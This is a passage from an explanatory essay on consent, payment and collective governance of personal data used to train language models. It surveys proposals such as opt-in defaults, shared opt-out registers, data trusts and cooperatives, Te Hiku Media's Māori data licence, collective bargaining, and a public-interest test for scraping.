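The model applies only partly to language models. A correlation of 0.8 between two people's traits is very high. A correlation of 0.3 would explain only 9% of the variance, although many weak clues together can still reveal a lot. Developers also train language models mainly to teach them how language works, not to estimate particular users' traits, and they don't pay for chats.

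What a model learns from other people's data can help it infer things about someone who refused consent. Because the model learns patterns that many people share, one user's refusal hardly affects the model's quality. The provider therefore has no reason to offer that user anything in return for consent, even if all its users' chats are worth a lot together.

### Viljoen's relational theory

The legal scholar Salomé Viljoen thinks these spillovers are the whole point of collecting data. *A Relational Theory of Data Governance* (2021) distinguishes the vertical relation between a person and the company that collects their data from the horizontal relations between that person and everyone who shares some relevant feature with them. Companies make much of their money from the horizontal relations, because data about some people lets them predict or influence others.

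Data protection law deals mostly with the vertical relation between a company and an individual. Consent, opt-outs and the right to object all concern what the company may do with that person's data, as would a right to be paid for it. Viljoen argues that such individual rights cannot address harms and benefits that arise between people, and that decisions about data should be made democratically because they affect whole groups.

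On this view, neither a user's consent nor a refusal is enough to determine whether training is justified. The man who asked a chatbot about his friend's multiple sclerosis cannot justify harm to the friend, or to other people with the disease, by agreeing to training. If training on such conversations helped doctors recognise the disease earlier, however, it might be justified even though some patients objected.

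The theory explains why the friend's position is so weak better than any of the three consent models does, but it has some uncomfortable consequences. Some harms still fall on individuals, as when a model reproduces one person's address, and a majority that gained from training could outvote the few people whom training endangers. It is also hard to say which group should decide about a general-purpose model, since it affects nearly everyone in different ways. While that is debated, a right to refuse at least gives people some protection, though it is weak.

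### The case for using more data

Those who favour wide use of data point out that spillovers can be good as well as bad. Everyone who uses a translation tool gains from text that other people wrote, and most users contributed none of it. If each person decides only for themselves, some will refuse to share their data even though sharing it would do them little harm and help many others.

Meta made a regional version of this argument in 2025. According to ITPro's *Meta just revived plans to train AI models with European user data*, the company said that its models needed varied data to understand European communities, and that it had a responsibility to make AI that was "actually built for" Europeans. This is most convincing for small languages and dialects, which have little other text available, and much less so for German or French, in which a developer can license or collect enormous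 amounts of writing.

In *Nonrivalry and the Economics of Data* (2020), the economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti argue that society gains when many companies use the same data, since one company's use leaves just as much for the others. But in their model, companies that own data tend to hoard it for fear of helping a competitor. The outcome is close to the best possible when consumers own the data, because they weigh their privacy against the benefits of selling to several companies. The argument for wide use therefore does not by itself justify letting each platform train on whatever data it holds.

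The public's gain also depends on how much the additional data improves the model. Lin and Strulov-Shlain cite the theory that more data is very valuable at first but soon becomes less so, after which a company's advantage comes mainly from having data that nobody else has. If that is true of language models, another ordinary post about bicycle tyres would barely improve a model already trained on many of them, and the public would lose almost nothing if it were left out. Unusual posts, such as those about a rare illness or in a dialect with few speakers, would still improve the model, but their authors are also the easiest to identify.

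## Proposals for fairer data governance

A single user who refuses to let a company train on their data has little bargaining power, and people mentioned in someone else's chat get no chance to refuse. Some reformers want to improve the choices that companies offer individuals. Others would let groups decide together, make companies pay for data, or prohibit some uses even when people consent.

### Better choices for individuals

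The simplest reform would make opt-in the default for chats, so the conversations of people who never open the settings would stay out of training. Anthropic used opt-in for consumers until 2025 and OpenAI still uses it for businesses, which shows that it is workable. The main obstacle is that a provider adopting opt-in alone gets less data than its rivals, but a law requiring all providers to use it would remove that disadvantage. Opt-in would not help the friend with multiple sclerosis, because the provider would still ask only the user.

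Providers could also let people use a feature without allowing training, as Google has announced it will do for chat history in Gemini. Feedback buttons need the same change, because a thumbs-up on Claude can override the user's opt-out. If the provider asked about training separately when a user gave feedback, the user could praise an answer without handing over a conversation that mentions a friend's diagnosis. The drawback is that this adds another question, and people who are asked too many click through them.

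Another proposal is a single refusal that binds many companies. California has a similar system for data brokers, which sell information about people they have no direct relationship with. Since January 2026, residents have been able to use a state website to send one deletion request to every registered broker. For AI training in the EU, Article 21 GDPR already lets people object by automated means when they use online services. A browser could therefore send a standard refusal to every chatbot and platform its user visits, but the refusal would not reach scrapers, because people never visit them.

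For scraped text, one shared register could replace the separate opt-out lists that the EDPB suggests companies keep. Developers would have to check it before collecting data or training a model. The register would record people's own refusals, whereas many robots.txt files reflect a software vendor's choice. As with a single company's list, it would be difficult to match common names and indirect descriptions to the right person. The register would also contain the details of many people who are hiding from someone, so a leak could endanger them. Its operator could store scrambled codes instead of names, but these work only for exact matches, so they would catch an email address but miss a misspelt name.

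### Consent tied to particular uses

Someone may be happy for a model to learn from their work but object to what people later do with it. Hutiri, Scheuerman and colleagues (2026), in *Yes, But Not Always. Generative AI Needs Nuanced Opt-in*, propose checking consent each time a user asks for an output. They write about creative works, not personal data in general. They work at Sony AI, part of a group that owns a large music business.

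In one proposed design, a software agent reads the user's request and identifies any named work or person. A second agent looks these up in a consent registry, where rights holders have entered their conditions. The system generates the output only if the request meets all of those conditions. Anyone who is not in the registry counts as having refused. Rights holders can change or withdraw their conditions or set an end date, and they can earn money each time a user draws on their work.

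Suppose a user asks for the song "Rolling in the Deep" in the voice of the singer Grimes. In this example, the registry allows people to combine Grimes's voice with their own recordings but not with somebody else's song, and it has no entry for "Rolling in the Deep". The system therefore refuses and suggests a request that would be allowed.

A similar check could stop a chatbot from answering questions about a private person by name. That would protect the cyclist from a curious neighbour, but not from someone asking who lost a job at a certain firm in her town in 2009. The check would also need an exception for public figures. Otherwise, a politician could block questions about a scandal by staying out of the registry. People who download a model could also run it without the check.

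Hutiri and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has established how accurately software could verify such conditions. It is also unclear who should run the registry and how it would work across countries with different laws. Famous artists would probably earn the most, since users ask for them by name. The check would not undo training, so people would still need a separate way to choose whether their data goes into the model.

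### Deciding as a group

Most people have neither the time nor the knowledge to negotiate with an AI company. Janssen, Cloete and Singh describe data intermediaries as a family of approaches that place another party between people and those who want their data, in order to rebalance power. The main forms differ in who makes the decisions and who gets the money:

| Form | Who decides | How data moves | How money moves |
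|---|---|---|---|
| Data trust | Trustees with a legal duty to the members | The trustees grant or refuse access on the members' behalf | Buyers pay the trust, which must use the money for its members |
| Data cooperative | Members, through votes and their own choices | The cooperative stores the data and releases it for approved projects | Any surplus goes back into the service or to members |
| Licensed EU intermediary | Each person or organisation that supplies data | A neutral broker connects suppliers and users | The broker charges for its service but may not use the data for itself |
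| Collective bargaining | Negotiators for a large group | The group withholds data until it has agreed terms | The company pays what the agreement requires |

A trust for chatbot users could let the provider train on members' chats to make medical answers more accurate, provided that it removed names first and did not publish the resulting model. If the trustees approved a bad deal, members could sue them. But the trustees would have no duty to non-members discussed in the chats, such as a member's friend with multiple sclerosis. Unless the trust's rules also protected these people, members could profit from information about them.

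European law makes it harder for a data trust to consent on its members' behalf, because consent must be specific and informed. In *Europeans should be allowed to trade personal data*, a 2026 paper for the Brussels think tank Bruegel, Heidhues, Jacobson and colleagues write that the GDPR prevents users from delegating their privacy choices to a third party. They think a software agent that carries out a user's instructions may be acceptable. A trust could therefore advise its members and negotiate for them, but might still have to ask each of them to consent to the final terms.

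### A health data cooperative

The Swiss cooperative MIDATA already lets its members store their health data on an encrypted platform and decide, study by study, whether researchers may use it. The members govern the cooperative at a general assembly and elect an ethics board that reviews researchers' requests, according to a February 2026 New York Times article by Zoë Hitzig quoted in MIDATA's *My Data*.

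MIDATA does not pay people for data. It compares its model to blood donation and reinvests any profit in its services. People take part in research through apps on its platform, which is based on open-source software from two Swiss universities. MIDATA reports that one health app, SERO, won prizes in 2024 and 2025. The prizes suggest that the services are useful, but they don't show that members could bargain with a large AI company.

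Training a chatbot would be much harder to govern this way. An ethics board can judge a study because the researchers have one question and a defined set of data, whereas a general-purpose model has a great many uses. MIDATA's members can also withdraw their data at any time, but if the cooperative supplied it for training, they could withdraw the stored copy and not what the model had learned from it.

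### Te Hiku Media and Māori data

Te Hiku Media, a broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand collectively owned by five Māori tribes, has gone further and built its own AI. It has broadcast in te reo Māori, the Māori language, since 1990. The Spinoff's *Reclaiming the future* describes its archive of about 1,000 hours of recordings, all contributed by speakers with full consent. Transcribing them by hand was slow, so the organisation decided to teach computers the language. More than 2,500 people contributed over 300 hours of speech in ten days during a campaign to collect training data, according to Lee's *Māori Speech AI Model Helps Preserve and Promote New Zealand Indigenous Language*, published on the chipmaker Nvidia's blog.

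The resulting system transcribes te reo Māori with 92% accuracy and mixed Māori-English speech with 82% accuracy, according to *Maori text to speech model spurns big techs values* (2026), Telkom University's copy of an IEEE Spectrum article.

In *He Reo Tuku Iho, He Reo Ora*, Te Hiku Media (2022) describes itself as the guardian of the data, not its owner. Its licence, named after *kaitiakitanga*, the Māori concept of guardianship, requires that any benefit flow back to the source of the data. Te Hiku decides on access requests according to Māori custom and does not release the data openly, arguing that open release would mostly help those who already have the resources to exploit it. According to the ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, the licence also forbids uses such as discrimination and covers partnerships with outside organisations.

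Much of the money has come from the state. Te Hiku won government funding in 2018 and again in 2019 for Papa Reo, a language technology platform that Indigenous Business Review's *Teaching the machines to speak* describes as a seven-year project. Public funding lets a small community build its own tools without selling its data, but the project depends on continued government support.

A smaller project at the University of Waikato followed similar principles. Te Taka Keegan and Kingsley Eng built an artificial voice from less than eight hours of recordings by one speaker, Ngaringi Katipa, who agreed to this use and was paid. In a test, 68 fluent listeners correctly distinguished the real voice from the artificial one 65% of the time, compared with 50% expected from guessing. Keegan is discussing guardianship of the voice with Katipa's three tribes. This project also relies on donations.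 Google gave some of the money without conditions, and a local company donated a year of hosting.

Both projects work partly because the tribes existed long before the data. People know who may speak for the tribes, and speakers of the language share an interest in keeping it alive. Chatbot users have no comparable community. A licence also cannot recall what others have already copied. ChatGPT and Claude answer fluently in te reo Māori, which Telkom University attributes to AI companies scraping Māori text and audio without permission.

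### Why Europe has so few licensed intermediaries

The EU hoped that intermediaries would spread if the law made them trustworthy. *The Data Governance Act and the EU's move towards facilitating data sharing*, an article on the proposed law, highlights cooperatives, which could negotiate terms for their members before the members consent. The Data Governance Act, which has applied since 2023, requires intermediaries to register with an authority, keep the service in a separate legal entity and not use the data for their own purposes.

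Few companies have registered as data intermediaries. SealMetrics' *Data intermediation*, a software vendor's guide, lists 27 registered providers in late 2025, although planners had expected 100 to 150 by 2024. It attributes the shortfall especially to the cost of the separate entity. Heidhues and colleagues say intermediaries lack a business model because the Act does not let them profit from trading data themselves. They also find the definition of an intermediary unclear.

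The restriction has a good purpose, since a broker that earned more by selling more data would have a reason to neglect the people it served. Taylor Wessing's *The Digital Omnibus proposal* explains that the pending EU reform would make registration voluntary. That would make it easier to start an intermediary, but would not give it any power over a developer that can scrape the same data for free. Zygmuntowski, Zoboli and Nemitz (2021), in *Embedding European values in data governance*, reject treating data as a commodity and argue for public data commons. These would need public money, but would not have to make a profit from each exchange.

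### Collective bargaining over data

Some researchers want people to bargain collectively over their data, as workers who can't negotiate individually do through unions. Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025) argue in *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* that competition pushes the price of a text towards zero because another copy costs almost nothing. The profit then goes to whoever has the money and computers to exploit the most information.

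One proposal is for trusted organisations to represent large groups of people in talks with AI companies. It mainly concerns journalists, researchers and artists, but also covers the records that chatbot users create. The talks would cover what the company may use the data for, what it must report and how it will pay contributors later. For example, the operators of several hundred forums could block AI crawlers together and offer a single licence on condition that the developer removes names.

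Vincent and colleagues present an untested plan, and much of what it requires does not exist yet. Competition law may treat joint negotiation over price as an illegal cartel, so they want regulators to declare such groups lawful. Negotiators also need better ways to estimate how much particular data improves a model, so that they can tell whether an offer is fair. The group must also be able to close off other sources, because a company will not pay for posts it can get from an old archive.

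Collective bargaining over data can be weakened if developers can get similar data from people outside the group. Even if nine in ten forums joined, a developer might learn nearly everything it needed about ordinary conversation from the remaining tenth. A group that holds something rare, such as recordings in a small dialect or accounts of an unusual illness, has much more leverage. Collective bargaining is therefore likely to work best for specialised data and worst for everyday chats and posts, which make up most of the personal data at issue.

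### Making platforms pay for more data

Heidhues and colleagues favour individual payments, but only after the law has changed the starting point. They propose that large platforms offer three versions of the same service:

- A free version that processes little personal data, which is the default.
- A subsidised version, in which the user receives money or another benefit for sharing more.
- A paid version with no data collection and no advertising.

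The free, private default gives users bargaining power because they will share more data only if the platform offers them something worth having. Under "consent or pay", users must give up either money or privacy. Heidhues and colleagues also propose that regulators test different consent screen designs, to keep platforms from steering users towards the choice that suits the platform. They would also ban trade in sensitive data.

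This proposal was designed for advertising and mentions AI training only in passing, but it would be easy to adapt. A chatbot provider could leave training off in the free version and offer extra messages to users who turned it on. The biggest companies have enough users to do this without an intermediary. It would not work for scraped data, since a scraper has no service to offer the people who wrote the text.

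The EDPB objected to such trade in 2019, when it wrote that personal data "cannot be considered as a tradeable commodity". Heidhues and colleagues reply with the example of a man who drives a digger. He has a fundamental right to move freely, yet he may accept wages to stay in the cab all day, because labour law protects him from the worst terms. The comparison is helpful but incomplete, because a user can't take data back out of a model the way the driver can quit and take his labour elsewhere. The driver also sells only his own time, whereas the chats a user sells may include other people's information, such as a friend's diagnosis.

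### What people would accept for their posts

Many people would sell their data cheaply. *Data marketplaces can increase the willingness to share social media data* (Alizadeh and Gilardi, 2025) reports two online experiments in which 2,500 American users of X were asked about sharing their archives from the platform. Some could only donate the data, while others received an offer from a single buyer or from a marketplace with many buyers. To encourage honest answers, the researchers told those with an offer that a sale would go ahead only if their price was no higher than a randomly drawn one. In the marketplace, at least 25 buyers also had to be willing to pay it.

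In each experiment, more than 60% of participants were willing to share. In the first, paid offers raised willingness by 12 to 25 percentage points compared with donation, and willingness was about 7 points higher with the marketplace than with the single buyer. 64% of participants asked for a price within the marketplace's suggested range, which was always below $2. In the second, a tool that removed sensitive data before the sale made no significant difference.

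Prices were per buyer, so someone who asked for $1 and found 25 buyers would earn $25. But no data was actually sold, as participants learned at the end, and the buyers were university researchers or smaller companies, not AI developers. The suggested prices probably influenced the answers, since Lin and Strulov-Shlain found that people value their data less when they see a lower price range. The experiments show that a market could attract sellers, but not that the price would be fair.

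### What an equal share would be worth

Even a large licensing deal would give each contributor very little. In 2024 Google reportedly agreed to pay Reddit about $60 million a year for access to its posts. If Reddit divided all of this equally among 70 million contributors, each would receive about 86 cents a year, or 43 cents if Reddit kept half, which might be less than the cost of sending the payment.

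Paying people for the use of their data in training would give each person only a small sum. Heidhues and colleagues estimate that Google and Meta had a combined net income of €149 billion in 2024, of which €30 billion to €45 billion came from Europe. If the companies divided the entire European share among the EU's roughly 450 million residents, each would get between €67 and €100 a year. Most of that profit comes from advertising, so the share people could claim for training would be much smaller.

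Payment is therefore a weak reason for an individual to accept training. A dollar does not compensate someone whose violent former partner finds them through an old post. The money could do more if contributors pooled it. With $60 million a year, they could fund independent tests of what models memorise, or language projects like Te Hiku's. They could also accept less money in return for better protection, such as the removal of names.

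Paying contributors equal shares would also treat a remark about tyres the same as a detailed account of a rare illness, although the account is probably more useful and riskier for its author. Paying per post would reward people for filling forums with machine-written text.

### Data that companies may not use

Payments and consent screens cannot protect people whom the company never asks. Lawmakers could instead prohibit training on certain data altogether. The strongest candidates are private messages, which several companies recently promised the Irish regulator not to use, and what people tell chatbots about somebody else's health. The GDPR's ban on processing sensitive data is weaker because explicit consent can lift it.

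A firm ban would protect the friend with multiple sclerosis even if the friend never learned of the chat. But it would depend on filters to recognise diagnoses, and filters miss some. It would also stop people with the disease from contributing their own experiences to a model that might help others. An exception for supervised projects could allow this, if an ethics board like MIDATA's checked each project and contributors gave only their own data.

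Another proposal is a duty of loyalty, which would require a company that people trust with their data to put their interests before its own, much as a doctor or lawyer must. Users would have this protection even if they had not read the terms, and they could sue a provider that used their confessions against them. Deciding what counts as disloyal would be difficult, because a provider would argue that training on users' data improves the chatbot for everyone, including them.

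The duty also protects only people who have a relationship with the company. A scraper has no relationship with the woman on the cycling forum, and a chatbot provider has none with the user's friend.

### The public-interest test for scraping

American law professors Solove and Hartzog (2025) argue in *The Great Scrape* that scraping personal data conflicts with nearly every principle of privacy law. They oppose a total ban because it would cripple search engines and much research and journalism. They also reject relying on consent, because websites could easily get users to click "accept" and then sell the data in what they call "backroom deals".

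They would treat large-scale scraping of personal data as a privilege, which a company has only if the scraping is necessary for the public interest. Four principles would guide the law:

- Scraping must not create an unreasonable risk of harm to individuals, disadvantaged groups or society.
- Its benefits to other people must outweigh the risks and be at least in proportion to what the scraper gains.
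- The process for deciding which uses are legitimate must be fair, open and representative.
- Scraped data must keep the usual protections of privacy law, unless one of them conflicts unreasonably with another public interest.

A company could still make a profit, but it would have to show a specific benefit to the public and support it with evidence. Greater efficiency at work or a general claim that the product will "improve your health" would not be enough. This is stricter than the legitimate interest test, which a company can pass by relying on its own commercial interest. A developer that wanted the cycling forum for a general chatbot might well fail, while a university that wanted to study how people coped with losing their jobs would have a better chance.

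Website operators would have duties too. Solove and Hartzog see protection against unwanted scraping as part of data security, so a forum's operator would have to watch for suspicious automated visitors and limit their access. Lawmakers could also set absolute limits, such as a ban on scraping for biometric purposes like face recognition.

The weak point is the meaning of "public interest". The professors admit that the framework will be difficult to create and will involve contested issues. A general-purpose model may help one person understand a diagnosis and another write spam, and nobody can assess all its uses in advance. A government might also decide that its own surveillance serves the public while a critical newspaper's scraping does not. The law would need an independent decision-maker and a right of appeal. Still, unlike most of the other proposals, the test covers harm to everyone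 in the data, including people without an account.

### Cost, representation, competition and innovation

Running the registers, auditing developers and paying trustees would be expensive, and the cost would burden a small developer more than Google. But the present system makes people find and fill in a separate form for each company. A shared register would replace many of those forms, and a fee based on the size of a developer's training set could fund it. Cooperatives are harder to finance. Te Hiku's reliance on public money suggests that governments that want cooperatives will have to fund them for years.

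Representation is a harder problem. A few active members may dominate a cooperative's assembly, and a union of forum users may not speak for people who are only mentioned in its members' posts. Solove and Hartzog warn that disadvantaged groups often get only token participation in decisions about technology. Vincent and colleagues would build on organisations people already belong to, such as unions, professional bodies and online communities. This approach would help journalists more than ordinary chatbot users. A trust for those users could reserve seats for patient groups and other outsiders, and let them block uses that would put non-members at risk.

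One objection is that strict rules weaken competition by protecting companies that already hold a lot of data. Solove and Hartzog accept this as an argument against banning all scraping, because large platforms could train on their own users' posts. The best answer is to apply equally strict rules to first-party data. Solove and Hartzog would also let websites use their own data only if they opened it to others for public-interest purposes. Groups of sellers could also abuse their power, and Vincent and colleagues acknowledge the risk of a cartel. Competition authorities could approve such groups only if members were free to leave and small developers got reasonable terms.

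The innovation objection is that less data makes models worse, particularly for people whose data is missing. Solove and Hartzog note that if scraping were legal in the United States but not in Europe, models would have less information about Europe. Vincent and colleagues reply that people supply better data when they share in the benefits and otherwise hide what they know. That is plausible, but nobody has tested it at the scale of a large language model. The Waikato voice shows that a narrow system can work with a few hours of recordings from one willing speaker. A general chatbot needs a vast amount of text, and its developer would have to license much of it or show that scraping it serves the public.
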